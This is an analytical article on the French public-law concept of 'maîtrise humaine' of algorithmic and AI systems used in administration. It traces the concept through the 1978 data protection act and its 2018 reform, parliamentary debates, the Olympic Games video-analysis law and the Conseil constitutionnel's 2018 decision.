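# Human mastery (maîtrise humaine) of AI systems in French public law

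## What "maîtrise humaine" means and the legal setting it belongs to

Maîtrise humaine, or human mastery, is the idea in French public law that people, and the public body answerable for an algorithm or AI system, must understand the system, direct it and be able to correct it. French administrations use such systems to calculate benefits, select taxpayers for inspection and allocate first-year university places. Parliament wrote the idea into statute in 2018, when it required the body responsible for certain automated decisions to ensure "la maîtrise du traitement algorithmique" (mastery of the algorithmic processing). The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French statutes, derived limits from that duty the same year. Regulators, ministries and scholars use various similar expressions, and it is unsettled whether these refer to one lasting concept or several passing ones.

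*Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (Conseil d'État, 2022), a study requested by the Prime Minister, gives the hypothetical example of an aid that goes to every applicant whose resources fall below X euros. If the ceiling is 1,000 euros a month and an applicant declares 1,040, a program compares the two figures and sends a refusal without any official opening the file. The government set the ceiling, developers turned the rule into code, and the agency that pays the aid put the code into service. Anyone at the agency could redo the calculation by hand. In that sense the agency has full command of its tool, although nobody there has looked at this applicant. Now suppose that 200 of the 1,040 euros are a one-off reimbursement that the rule's drafters never considered. The program has still compared the figures correctly, but if the rule leaves any room for her situation, the applicant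 needs a person with the power to look at her file. The study uses the term "effet de toise", after the gauge for measuring people's height, for the danger that a program will fit every case into categories its designers fixed beforehand, to the detriment of unusual cases.

### Decisions, controllers and institutions

The refusal is an individual administrative decision (décision administrative individuelle), a public body's decision about a named person, such as the grant of a benefit or the refusal of a permit. The regulation that set the ceiling is not one, since it applies to everybody. The refusal is also a fully automated decision, because it rests exclusively on automated processing. Article 47 of the 1978 data protection act (loi informatique et libertés) in principle prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal effects for a person or significantly affect them. It makes an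 exception, under certain conditions, for individual administrative decisions.

In a partly automated decision, an official receives an algorithm's output and, at least formally, makes the decision. In 2022 the Conseil d'État found that most AI systems in French administration were decision aids of this kind and that full automation was still rare. It saw little difficulty in automating a simple comparison of figures, where the law leaves the official no choice. Discretion is harder to program, and the Conseil d'État questioned how code could determine whether a proposed building would spoil the character of its surroundings.

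The line between full and partial automation is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Conseil d'État would treat a decision as fully automated whenever the official's role is purely formal, either because the official lacks the time or skills to form an independent view or because only the machine's recommendation counts in practice. The Conseil de l'Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation, also describes the line as often blurred and notes the term "quasi-automated" decision-making for cases in between.

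The data controller (responsable du traitement) is the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Here it is usually the administration, even when a company wrote the software. The 2018 duty falls on the controller as an institution, while an individual official carries out human review.

The Conseil constitutionnel, the Conseil d'État, the CNIL and the CNAF recur in what follows. Under the code of administrative justice, as reproduced by Legifrance, the state's online collection of law, the Conseil d'État is the supreme administrative court and also gives opinions on the bills the government prepares. Its 2022 study comes from its advisory side and, unlike its judgments, binds nobody. The CNIL is the data protection authority. Its director of compliance, Thomas Dautieu, told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, that its mission is to guarantee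 that public and private data files comply with the 1978 act and with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation. The CNAF is the national family benefits fund, which scores benefit recipients to choose whom to check.

### The word "maîtrise"

French speakers use maîtrise for the command a person has of something through knowing it, such as a language, a craft or an instrument. A maître is a master and, in primary school, a teacher. The Conseil d'État uses the word in this everyday way when it worries that automatic correctors lower people's "maîtrise de l'orthographe", their command of spelling. Elsewhere in the same study it writes of the public sector's capacity to "maîtriser les risques", where the sense is closer to keeping something within bounds. The word covers both knowledge and control, and someone who has maîtrise of a thing can normally control it because they know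 it.

"Control" only partly translates maîtrise, because it conveys power over a thing but not knowledge of it. It is also easily confused with the French contrôle, which very often means a check or an inspection. A contrôle fiscal is a tax audit, and an act that is "sous le contrôle du juge" is open to review by a court. The word comes from contre-rôle, a duplicate register that a clerk used to verify the original. A tax inspector can carry out a contrôle of a company's accounts without running the company, and an auditor can check an algorithm without being able to change it. "Mastery" sounds a little stiff in English, but it keeps maîtrise distinct from contrôle.

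The closest thing to an official definition comes from the making of the 2018 statute. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), by the data protection bill's rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale, sought to define the duty of mastery as the ability to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in intelligible form, how the processing worked in their case. Forteza added that this would stop administrations from making automatic individual decisions with algorithms that they "no longer master" and cannot explain. She gave the example of deep learning, in which a many-layered network derives its own rules from data.

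Her note leaves unclear whether mastery means only the ability to explain. If it does, an agency that clearly explains a badly designed formula has done its duty. But her addition to the bill begins with "afin de" (in order to), which makes explanation the purpose of mastery and suggests that mastery is something more. The duty also covers the processing's "évolutions", its changes over time, and to "no longer" master something implies having mastered it before. On that wording, an agency would have to notice when its system drifts, and presumably respond. The enacted text fits this broader meaning better than the explanatory note does, and the note does not bind a court.

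*Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2020), a report from ENA, then the state's school for senior officials, recommends better maîtrise of the "life cycle" of public algorithms. Maîtrise in this sense requires more than a single inspection before launch.

### Mastery of the system and a person's part in one decision

The phrase "keeping humans in control" is used for two different things, either of which can exist without the other. A public body may have mastery of a system, meaning that its staff know what rules the system applies, can change them, and can stop the system. A person may also take part in an individual decision, either before it goes out or when the recipient contests it.

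The income-ceiling program shows mastery of a system with no person in the decision. Applicants can also get real human attention from a town that has no mastery of its system. Suppose a town hall buys a model to rank applications for social housing. An official reads every file, meets the applicants and departs from the ranking about one time in ten, but nobody at the town hall can state what weight the model gives to a past rent debt, or whether last month's update changed that weight. An applicant who asks why she was ranked fortieth will learn what the official thought of her file, but not why the model put her there.

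The Conseil d'État rejects the idea that more human involvement always means more protection, because machines increasingly outperform people on some tasks, such as spotting disease in medical images. It warns that a human step may even give "l'illusion de la maîtrise" and falsely reassure the public. When an official signs thousands of decisions without ever being in a position to refuse one, it writes, the signature is only a screen for a complete abdication to the machine. No human then has a genuine part in the decision, and the signature does not show whether anyone has mastery of the system.

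The two objects need different remedies. A wrong formula harms everyone it applies to, so the agency has to correct the code and reopen past cases. When a correct formula gives a bad result in an unusual case, an official must be able to depart from it. The two are connected, because the administration's design choices for the whole system determine how far an official can intervene in a single case. The Conseil d'État gives the example of a computer that blocks an official with "vous ne pouvez pas…" (you cannot…) when the case justifies going ahead. It prefers a warning that the official can override, with a log of every override.

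### The neighbouring expressions

"Intervention humaine" (human intervention) applies to individual decisions. The Conseil d'État's 2014 study on digital technology and fundamental rights recommended that such intervention be real and not merely formal. A member of Parliament later asked the government, in a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, what it planned to do about this recommendation. Concern about merely formal human intervention therefore predates the 2018 duty.

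"Contrôle humain", the French rendering of "human oversight" in the EU's AI Act, concerns a system in operation. Article 14 of the Act requires it for high-risk systems. The Conseil d'État, working from the draft Act, listed what the overseer must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its results, detect anomalies and switch it off if necessary. These abilities cover much of mastery, but not rewriting the rules or explaining an outcome to the person concerned. The phrase has also entered French legislative drafting. The Senate's version of the bill on the 2024 Olympic Games required algorithmic processing to include human oversight measures. In *Amendement n° CL454*, Vuilletet, the rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale, agreed with the aim but objected that a processing operation does not in itself contain human oversight, and that its supplier is the one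 who can provide such guarantees. His wording, which was adopted, applies the requirement to how the processing was designed.

"Garantie humaine" (human guarantee) comes from health ethics and covers both sides of the distinction. It can apply within one patient's care. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, the bioethics law wrote the principle into the public health code as Article L. 4001-3, under which a health professional who chooses to use a medical device with AI must inform the patient. The term can also refer to supervision of a system. The Conseil d'État reports that a French dental health association, the Union française pour la santé bucco-dentaire, has tried out a "collège de garantie humaine" for an image-recognition tool. Care institutions, patients and the tool's designer sit on it, with advice from independent dentists. It meets every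 quarter, examines results at random or after incident reports, and considers whether the tool needs correcting.

"Primauté humaine" (human primacy) is the broadest of these expressions. It is the first of seven principles that the Conseil d'État proposed for trustworthy public AI, and it covers human supervision, limits on dependence, and the treatment of machine errors as human errors. It also extends to matters far from either object of mastery, such as the working conditions of people who label training data, sometimes abroad. One corollary is that liability for damage should fall on the person or body that "maîtrise" (masters) the system, never on the system itself.

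The CNIL used a looser idiom in the title of its 2017 report on a public debate about algorithms, *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main*. "Garder la main" means roughly "to keep the upper hand", without specifying over what. The English "human in the loop" is no more precise. The Conseil d'État notes that European expert guidelines use it for a person who intervenes in every decision cycle, while AI engineers more often mean the people who evaluate a machine-learning model and improve it through feedback. The term can therefore refer to a person's role in a single decision or in the system as a whole.

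### The statutory phrase and a false friend

The exact words "maîtrise humaine" do not appear in any of the main French provisions on these questions, including Article 47 of the 1978 act, the rules on algorithmic decisions in the code that governs relations between the public and the administration, and Article L. 4001-3 of the public health code. The phrase may appear occasionally in some other field, but it is not an established statutory term. Article 47 requires the controller to master the processing ("maîtrise du traitement algorithmique"). Adding "humaine" tends to draw attention to the person involved in the individual decision, to whom those words do not refer.

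The word maîtrise also appears in another binding text, with a different meaning. Article 4 of the French version of the AI Act, in its 2024 wording, concerns "la maîtrise de l'IA", where the English version has "AI literacy". It obliges companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems to see that the staff who operate them have adequate knowledge and skills. This is a training duty, so an agency could train every employee well and still use a model that nobody can explain to a claimant.

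French commentary does not always distinguish the two. *Article 4 du Règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a law-firm note (Walle, 2024), begins with staff knowledge and skills, then presents "maîtrise de l'IA" as the basis for effective human supervision, transparency and even human-centred design. Staff who understand a system are better placed to supervise it, but the AI Act deals with supervision in Article 14, and the French duty to explain a decision to the person concerned comes from the 1978 act as amended in 2018.

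## What the statutes say, from 1978 to today

### The 1978 act and its recast in 2004

The data protection act of 6 January 1978 opens with the words "L'informatique doit être au service de chaque citoyen" (information technology must serve every citizen), which remain in its first article. The article adds that computing must not harm human identity, human rights, private life, or individual and public freedoms. So general a principle would be hard for a court to apply to a benefits program, but Articles 2 and 3 of the original act set more specific rules. Article 2 concerned decisions that involve "une appréciation sur un comportement humain" (a judgment on human behaviour). Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile, while administrations and companies could use one as long as it was not the "seul fondement" (sole basis) of the decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right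 to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing whose results were used against them.

The 1978 law required a person to take part in certain decisions and gave the people affected a right to an explanation, but it did not require the body running the computer to maintain any particular degree of mastery over it.

Parliament rewrote the act in 2004 to take account of a 1995 European directive, and moved the ban to Article 10. Forteza's committee report on the 2018 bill, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (2018), describes the law just before the reform. No decision with legal effects for a person could rest solely on processing meant to define that person's profile or evaluate aspects of their personality. The ban did not cover decisions made in concluding or performing a contract if the person had had a chance to comment, or decisions that granted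 a person's request. Article 39 gave people the right to know and contest the logic of the processing, within the limits of copyright.

The recast also defined the data controller. Under the *Loi Informatique et libertés* (2016), the act as it stood in December of that year, this is the body that determines the purposes and means of the processing, unless a specific text designates someone else.

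The old ban applied only to profiles and evaluations of personality. The income-ceiling program does not evaluate personality, so under the wording of Article 10 an agency could probably have run it without an official long before 2018.

### The Digital Republic law of 2016

A member of Parliament asked the government about the Conseil d'État's advice that human intervention should be real. In its reply, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government welcomed most of the proposals in the Conseil's study and pointed to the law for a Digital Republic of 7 October 2016, which it presented as a commitment to openness. That law gives people more information about algorithms but does not change the official's role in the decision.

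Its main provision on the subject is Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. An individual decision based on algorithmic processing must carry an explicit notice informing the person concerned ("comporte une mention explicite en informant l'intéressé"), wording already in the Sénat's print of the bill. On request, the administration must then communicate the rules that define the processing and the main features of its implementation. Article L. 312-1-3 also informs the general public by requiring administrations to publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions.

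The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) set the procedure for individual requests. A month's silence from the administration counts as a refusal. Applicants are entitled to know how and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, the parameters and any weights applied to their own case, and the operations carried out. According to Forteza's report, someone with these four items can replay the calculation. This is plainly true for the income ceiling, but for a statistical model with several hundred variables, a citizen would also need the software and probably help.

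Article L. 311-3-1 exempts the secrets that Article L. 311-5 protects, including those concerning public security and the search for offences. An agency can rely on this exemption to withhold the rules it uses to look for fraud.

The word maîtrise entered this body of law through a different provision of the same statute. Article 16 requires administrations to "préserver la maîtrise, la pérennité et l'indépendance de leurs systèmes d'information" (preserve the mastery, durability and independence of their information systems). The next sentence encourages free software and open formats. Parliament was concerned about public bodies that depend on a supplier, cannot read their own source code, or lose a service when a contract ends. Article 16 does not mention decisions about individuals and creates no rights. Participants in the 2018 debate nevertheless treated it as a precursor. Forteza's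 report records the government's view that Article 16 had already affirmed the obligation to master algorithms. The Conseil d'État also referred to an existing principle that the administration must master its computer systems, but located it in the code.

### Who wrote the mastery sentence, and why

The GDPR, which was to apply from 25 May 2018, let member states authorise fully automated decisions by national law if that law contained suitable safeguards. The French government wanted to use this freedom for administrative decisions. Belloubet (2017), who presented the bill *Projet de loi relatif à la protection des données personnelles* as justice minister, justified this on the grounds that the administration might become "100 % dématérialisée" (entirely paperless) and that the public was demanding faster decisions.

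The draft went first to the government's two statutory advisers. In its opinion of 30 November 2017, the CNIL objected that the draft reversed a general and major principle of systematic human intervention in decisions with legal effects. It regretted that nobody had first studied how to secure such intervention, and gave as an example "un contrôle humain garantissant la maitrise de l'algorithme" (human oversight guaranteeing mastery of the algorithm). The CNIL treated mastery as something that human oversight produces. Its objection about a general principle was somewhat overstated, because Article 10 was narrow, but it was right that the draft would for the first time allow an administration to decide on a profile alone.

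A week later, on 7 December, the general assembly of the Conseil d'État adopted its own opinion. It found that the only safeguard in the draft was the information due under Article L. 311-3-1, and it considered another one necessary. Whenever processing includes an algorithm that may lead to an individual administrative decision, the controller should have to equip itself to master the algorithm and to document the steps it takes, notably for the CNIL. The Conseil d'État reasoned that, because human action no longer had to come between the processing and the decision, it was essential to "garantir à tout instant une maîtrise humaine complète des algorithmes" (guarantee complete human mastery of the algorithms at every moment). This included the ability to interrupt them, above all where an algorithm can learn and so change its own logic without prior human validation.

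Six days later, the government filed its bill with a new sentence in Article 14, under which the controller "s'assure de la maîtrise du traitement algorithmique et de ses évolutions" (ensures mastery of the algorithmic processing and of its changes). The government almost certainly added it in response to the opinion of the Conseil d'État, which had found no safeguard beyond information in the draft it examined. The opinion uses the exact phrase "maîtrise humaine", which does not appear in French statutes.

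The bill left out much of the Conseil d'État's advice. It contained no duty to document, did not mention interruption, and dropped the words "at every moment" and "human". It was also narrower in scope. The Conseil d'État had in mind any algorithm that might lead to an individual decision, but the government applied the duty of mastery only to the fully automated decisions that its new exception allowed. The duty therefore did not cover decision aids, the most common kind of system in French administration.

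The sentence replaced the old third paragraph of Article 10. According to the summary of the earlier law in Forteza's report, that paragraph dealt with contracts and favourable decisions. The report also describes it as a right to obtain human intervention, state one's view and contest the decision, but those rights come from the European regulation. The old Article 10 contained no express right to human intervention that the 2018 reform could remove, though its ban made such a right unnecessary in the cases it covered.

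The government told the committee that the new duty of mastery followed from disclosure, because an agency must know its rules, including updates, to communicate them faithfully to anyone who asks. It expected people to intervene at the start, by setting the rules and having the algorithm apply them, and again afterwards, when someone reported a special situation that called for a different result. It did not consider having a person between the algorithm's output and the notification to be the main issue. This account works well for a tax scale but much less well for a model that derives its weights from past files, because no official set those weights.

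Forteza raised this difficulty in her report, complaining that the bill applied the same safeguards to very different tools. Some algorithms strictly apply the law or record objective facts, as in her example of calculating income tax. Others detect fraud or risks to children and yield only a probability. Self-learning algorithms can change over time. But she did not propose a separate regime for each. Her committee adopted her amendment tying mastery to the ability to explain. According to its explanatory note, the explanation should cover the consequences for the person, but neither the amendment's operative text nor the enacted article mentions them.

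The preparatory documents disagree about which algorithms the sentence excludes. Forteza's note names deep learning. Her report concludes that the sentence explicitly prohibits decisions based on a self-learning or "black box" algorithm, although the sentence mentions neither. Self-learning and opacity are different properties. An agency may be unable to explain the results of a deep network that it trained once and then froze, while a simple formula that updates one coefficient every month revises itself but is easy to explain. The enacted words "évolutions" and "expliquer" cover both problems. The Conseil d'État had asked for human validation and an off switch for learning systems, but had not proposed to ban them. The Conseil constitutionnel took up self-revising algorithms within weeks.

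Whether "maîtrise" in the statute also covers the rest of the Conseil d'État's advice is debatable. Forteza's report quotes the passage on interruption in full, so the committee knew what the Conseil d'État meant by the word. The committee then chose to spell out only explanation, and a lawyer for an agency could fairly cite that choice against a broader reading. The ordinary meaning of the word still seems to include the ability to stop the processing, since someone who cannot switch off a machine has not mastered it, but a duty to keep documents for the CNIL is harder to find there.

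### Objections and alternatives in Parliament

Communist deputies and their allies wanted no exception at all. *Amendement n° 119* (Peu, Azerot and colleagues, 2018) proposed deleting Article 14, but the Assemblée nationale rejected it. Another opposition amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, set out the legal objection more fully. French judges treat an administration's failure to examine a person's file individually as an error of law. The deputies who moved the amendment argued that automation would deny people that examination and reinforce discrimination, for instance by employment status and place of residence. Their objection is strongest where the official has discretion. In the income-ceiling case, an individual examination would usually lead to the same refusal, though it might not for the applicant with the one-off reimbursement.

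*Amendement n° CL45* (Bernalicis, Autain and colleagues, 2018), from the left-wing group La France insoumise, would have had the CNIL inspect algorithms for fairness and discrimination, with citizens taking part directly. The experiment would have run for up to three years in ministries that volunteered. The group had in mind the systems of the tax administration, the employment service and the family benefit funds. Nobody defended the amendment in committee and it fell. The enacted article provides for no such outside inspection and leaves each controller to judge its own mastery in the first instance.

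In the Senate the rapporteur, Sophie Joissains, tried to limit which decisions a machine could take alone. According to the Sénat's records, her amendment would have allowed full automation only for processing that strictly applies legal rules to facts whose existence and legal classification someone has established on another basis. The aid with an income ceiling would pass this test once the agency had verified the income. A program that infers from spending patterns that two people live as a couple would fail, because the processing itself would establish the fact. Her test would have been easier for a court to apply than the duty of mastery, because the court could look at the task without assessing what the agency understands of its software. But it exempted acts taken under powers of inspection or investigation, which probably included much of the scoring that worried the other critics.

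The enacted article does not contain the Senate's restriction. It does make nullity the sanction for a missing notice, which was also disputed. An amendment at the new reading in the Assemblée nationale proposed to reserve nullity for decisions taken solely on the basis of an algorithm, on the grounds that the bill concerned only those decisions, while Article L. 311-3-1 covers every decision taken on the basis of an algorithm. The Conseil d'État's opinion could suggest that the 2016 law had already authorised solely algorithmic decisions, since it said that the law anticipated the European authorisation by accepting that an administration could decide on the basis of an algorithm. The 2016 law required a notice on decisions based on an algorithm, but did not lift Article 10's ban on certain decisions with no other basis.

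The Assemblée nationale adopted the final text on 14 May 2018, and it became the act of 20 June 2018. An ordinance of December 2018 renumbered the whole data protection act with effect from 1 June 2019, and Article 10 became Article 47. In the bill, the government had requested the power to rewrite the data protection act to make it easier to understand, without reopening Parliament's choices.

### Article 47 and its conditions

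Article 47 first provides that no judicial decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The word "seul" ("sole") does not appear in this rule, nor did it in 1978, so a judge may not base such a decision even partly on a personality score.

The article then sets out the general ban on decisions made "sur le seul fondement d'un traitement automatisé de données à caractère personnel" (on the sole basis of automated processing of personal data), including profiling. Since 2018 the ban has not depended on an evaluation of personality, so it covers even a simple comparison of two figures. An amendment by the rapporteur gave the article its present structure of a principle followed by exceptions. The Assemblée nationale published the amendment with a note that it was editorial in appearance.

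One exception concerns contracts and explicit consent, and mostly benefits companies. The person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. *Amendement n° 127* (Forteza, 2018) also required the controller to disclose the rules and main features of the processing on request, except for secrets protected by law. This extended to these decisions a transparency requirement that the 2016 law had imposed on administrations.

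The exception for individual administrative decisions has conditions of its own:

- The agency must comply with Article L. 311-3-1, and the decision must carry the explicit notice "à peine de nullité" (on pain of nullity). This sanction has applied since 1 July 2020.
- The person must be able to bring an administrative appeal, which means asking the agency or its superior authority to reconsider.
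- The processing must not involve sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership. An agency cannot use this exception to award fully automatically a disability benefit that turns on a medical condition.
- The controller must ensure mastery of the processing and its changes, so as to be able to explain to the person how it was applied to them.
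- No agency may decide the administrative appeal itself solely by automated processing.

The last of these conditions requires human involvement, but only when someone appeals. In its opinion on the draft, the CNIL had said that the mere possibility of an administrative appeal did not generally satisfy the European regulation. The enacted text partly addresses that criticism by requiring a person to take some part in answering the appeal. But the article does not specify how closely that person must examine the file, and the condition does not help applicants who do not know they can appeal.

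The rules differ oddly between public and private bodies. If a bank automatically refuses a customer under the contract exception, the customer can demand human intervention, but the article does not require the bank to master its algorithm. A public agency does have that duty, but a claimant it automatically refuses can reach a person only by appealing.

Article 47 applies the duty of mastery to "ces décisions", meaning fully automated decisions. An agency might try to avoid this duty by having an official click on each result. If the click is purely formal, the Conseil d'État's approach would bring the decision back under Article 47, but someone has to prove that the click is a formality. If the official really does decide, the agency owes the notice and the rules under Article L. 311-3-1, but Article 47 does not require it to master the tool that advised the official.

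Nullity applies when the notice is missing, but not when mastery is missing. In the second case, the CNIL can use the general powers listed in Belloubet's bill: a reprimand, an order to comply, or a restriction or ban on the processing. The bill ruled out fines and daily penalties where the State itself runs the processing, and the act still does. The exemption covers "l'État", so a town or a separate public body such as the CNAF cannot rely on it. A claimant can also ask an administrative court to annul the decision.

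Police and criminal justice files have a stricter regime, now in Article 95 of the act. The Conseil d'État noted that the bill transposed the European directive without the exceptions made elsewhere, because the government did not want fully automated decisions in this field. The Conseil d'État also had an express ban on discriminatory profiling added. Since fully automated decisions are unlawful in this field, Article 95 does not have to include a duty of mastery to compensate for them.

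### University admissions, online disputes, medicine and the Olympic Games

Three months before the data protection act, Parliament made a special rule for university admissions in the act of 8 March 2018, which created the legal basis for Parcoursup, the national platform on which school leavers apply for higher education. Under Article L. 612-3 of the education code, teaching teams in each institution examine the applications. To protect the secrecy of their deliberations, the article treats the obligations of L. 311-3-1 and L. 312-1-3 as "réputées satisfaites" (deemed satisfied) once candidates are informed that they may ask for the criteria, the way the team examined their application, and the educational reasons for the decision.

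Because the article assumes that a team deliberates, it lets the team withhold any ranking tool it has used. The word *maîtrise* does not occur in these provisions. The article requires more disclosure for the national platform itself. When the ministry discloses the source code, it must include the specifications and the algorithm, and an ethics and science committee reports to Parliament.

Parliament reused the 2018 sentence only in the justice reform act of 23 March 2019. The act regulates online conciliation, mediation and arbitration services, many of them private. Under Article 4-3, which it added to a 2016 act on the justice system, these services "ne peuvent avoir pour seul fondement un traitement algorithmique ou automatisé" (cannot have algorithmic or automated processing as their sole basis). A service that uses such processing must tell the parties and obtain their express consent.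 The controller must ensure "la maîtrise du traitement et de ses évolutions" so that it can explain to any party who asks, in detail and in intelligible form, how the processing was applied to them.

Article 4-3 uses almost the same words as Article 47, but it requires mastery in addition to compulsory human involvement, whereas Article 47 makes mastery a condition for doing without a human decision-maker. This weakens the idea that French law treats mastery simply as a substitute for human intervention. It also shows that legislators could have imposed the duty of mastery on decision aids used by the administration.

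The bioethics act of 2 August 2021 placed the medical rule in Article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, which covers medical devices whose algorithm was trained on massive data. A health professional who decides to use one "s'assure que la personne concernée en a été informée" (makes sure that the person concerned has been informed of it) and that, where relevant, this person has been told of the resulting interpretation. Professionals must have access to the patient's data used in the processing and to the results. Designers must make sure that users can understand how the device works.

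This article does not contain the expression "garantie humaine", although commentators present it as the source of that guarantee. It does not require the professional to verify, override or monitor anything. It presupposes that the professional decides, and provides for both the professional and the patient to be informed. Nor does it require the supervisory panels that the expression has inspired, such as the dentists' panel. Those panels are based on practice and professional ethics.

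Article 10 of the act of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games comes nearest to giving people continuous power over a running system. It authorised, as an experiment, software that analyses camera images to detect predetermined events at large sporting, recreational or cultural gatherings. The software may only draw attention to these events. It may not use biometric identification or facial recognition, and its signals "ne peuvent fonder, par eux-mêmes, aucune décision individuelle ni aucun acte de poursuite" (cannot by themselves be the basis for any individual decision or act of prosecution). The systems "demeurent en permanence sous le contrôle des personnes chargées de leur mise en œuvre" (remain permanently under the control of the people in charge of operating them). Here *contrôle* means something close to the English "control" rather than inspection, since an occasional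 inspection could not be permanent.

The same article requires a test phase before use, automatic records for tracing how the system operated, and a way to interrupt it at any time, so an official who could only monitor the system would not meet these requirements. The prefect, the State's representative in the département, authorises each use and can end it when the conditions no longer hold.

The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it in the transport security act of April 2025, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension because it had too little connection with the original bill. The government then proposed a new end date of 31 December 2027 in its bill on the 2030 Winter Games, and the Senate voted for it in June 2025. The debate was about how long the experiment should last, and the 2023 wording on permanent control did not change.

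### The formulas side by side

| Provision | Who must keep control | Over what | At what moment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection act, Article 47, courts | The judge | An assessment of a person's behaviour | When deciding | Appeal against the judgment |
| Article 47, duty of mastery (2018) | The data controller | The algorithm behind fully automated administrative decisions, and its changes | Throughout use, and when explaining a decision | CNIL measures, with no fine on the State; annulment by a court |
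| Article 47, administrative appeals (2018) | The authority that hears the appeal | The decision on the appeal | After the person contests | Annulment by a court |
| Article L. 311-3-1 (2016) | The administration, as a duty to disclose | The rules of any algorithm used in an individual decision | At notification and on request | Nullity for a missing notice, if the decision is fully automated |
| Digital Republic law, Article 16 (2016) | Administrations | Their information systems | Continuously | None specified |
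| Education code, Article L. 612-3 (2018) | The teaching team | The examination of applications | Before the decision; reasons on request | Annulment by a court |
| Article 4-3, online dispute services (2019) | The service's data controller | The processing and its changes, with a compulsory human part | During the service and on request | None specified in the article |
| Public health code, Article L. 4001-3 (2021) | The health professional; the designer for explainability | The use of a learning medical device | When using it and informing the patient | None specified in the article |
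| Olympic Games act, Article 10 (2023) | The people who operate the system | Video analysis and its alerts | Permanently | The prefect can end the authorisation |

The oldest shared mechanism is the ban on decisions based solely on a machine's output. It appears in the 1978 act, Article 47, the rules on police files, Article 4-3 on online disputes and the Olympic Games act, which uses the words "par eux-mêmes". In each case Parliament relied on a person being present when the decision is made, and did not address whether the institution understands its system.

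Article 47 and Article 4-3 both require mastery in the strict sense, because a named controller must know the processing well enough, over time, to explain a particular result. Article L. 311-3-1 is related but demands less. An agency could satisfy it by passing on a supplier's accurate description of the rules, even if nobody on its staff could check or amend them.

Article 16 of the Digital Republic law and Article 47 both use the word "maîtrise" but have little else in common. Public control of software may well help an agency explain its decisions, but an agency that owns all its code can still be unable to explain what a learned model did. In the AI Act, "maîtrise de l'IA" is a training duty, which is even less related to Article 47.

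The Olympic Games act, by contrast, contains much of the substance of human mastery without using the word *maîtrise*. In 2017 the Conseil d'État described complete human mastery as continuous and as including the power to interrupt. Parliament left both features out of the 2018 sentence, but in 2023 it wrote them into the act's rules on video analysis under the name *contrôle*.

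## What the constitutional and administrative courts have required

Two days after Parliament's final vote, Bruno Retailleau and other senators referred the data protection act to the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews a statute before promulgation if at least sixty members of either house request it. In paragraphs 65 to 72 of its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the court upheld the exception that allows fully automated administrative decisions. It also derived from the duty of mastery a limit on algorithms that can revise their own rules, although Parliament had not written that limit down.

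The senators argued that an administration that lets an algorithm decide gives up its power to assess individual situations. They relied on Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, the source of the constitutional guarantee of rights, and on Article 21 of the Constitution, which gives the Prime Minister the power to make regulations. They also objected to algorithms they called "auto-apprenants" (self-learning). If such a program revises its own rules, they argued, the administration cannot know which rules produced a given decision, and it has in effect handed its regulatory power to software. They argued that nobody could publish these rules beforehand either, because nobody could determine them in advance. The senators added that nothing guaranteed the legality of the rules an algorithm applied, and that the provision either had no legal effect or was too complex to understand.

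Their argument about individual appraisal applies even to a simple program that compares an income with a ceiling, but their arguments about regulatory power and publication apply mainly to software that changes its own criteria.

### Rules fixed in advance

The court held that the act merely lets the administration assess a person's situation through an algorithm alone, "en fonction des règles et critères définis à l'avance par le responsable du traitement" (according to rules and criteria defined in advance by the data controller). The act does not allow the administration to make decisions without a legal basis or to apply rules other than those of the law in force. The administration therefore gave up none of its regulatory power.

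On this reasoning, the appraisal takes place before anyone applies, when someone chooses the criteria that the program will match against each person's data. This describes a tax scale fairly well, but it fits badly where the law leaves room for judgment. Since its *Crédit foncier de France* judgment of 1970, the Conseil d'État has allowed agencies to adopt general guidelines for discretionary benefits, provided that they still examine each case and can depart from the guidelines in particular circumstances. A program that decides alone cannot take account of a circumstance that nobody coded. The constitutional court did not discuss this difficulty, and in practice the applicant's remedy is an appeal, which an official has to consider.

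The reference to the law in force limits what a controller can put into the software, and a dispute over university admissions shows how a court can enforce that limit. Until 2018 a national system called APB (Admission post-bac) allocated first-year places. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), APB ranked applicants for oversubscribed non-selective courses by school district, order of preference and family situation, and gave random numbers to those still tied. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État annulled a ministerial circular on the procedure. It held that no text or principle prohibited drawing lots, but that the education code set an exhaustive list of criteria, so the ministry could use lots only exceptionally, to separate a small number of applicants. The judges could decide this from the circular and the education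 code, without asking how well the ministry understood its software.

In August 2017, the CNIL had already ordered the ministry to correct the full automation of the APB procedure, which it considered contrary to the old Article 10. The CNIL read the article's ban on profile-based decisions broadly, since APB used only a few administrative criteria.

### Three conditions, then mastery

The court listed three of the act's conditions for letting an algorithm decide alone: the notice, with disclosure on request; an administrative appeal with human involvement; and the ban on sensitive data. It added that a judge hearing the case can require the administration to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

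The court inferred from the duty to inform that no individual decision may rest exclusively on an algorithm if the administration cannot communicate how the algorithm works without harming one of the secrets listed in Article L. 311-5. An agency may still keep its fraud-detection rules secret, but a person must then make the decision. The list ends with other secrets protected by law, which might include a supplier's trade secrets. If it does, an agency that buys a model on strict confidentiality terms can no longer base individual decisions on that model alone.

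This safeguard works only if people can obtain the information. In their empirical study *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues conclude that the right to this information is ineffective. The constitutional court had no such evidence in 2018 because it was reviewing the text of an act that no agency had yet applied.

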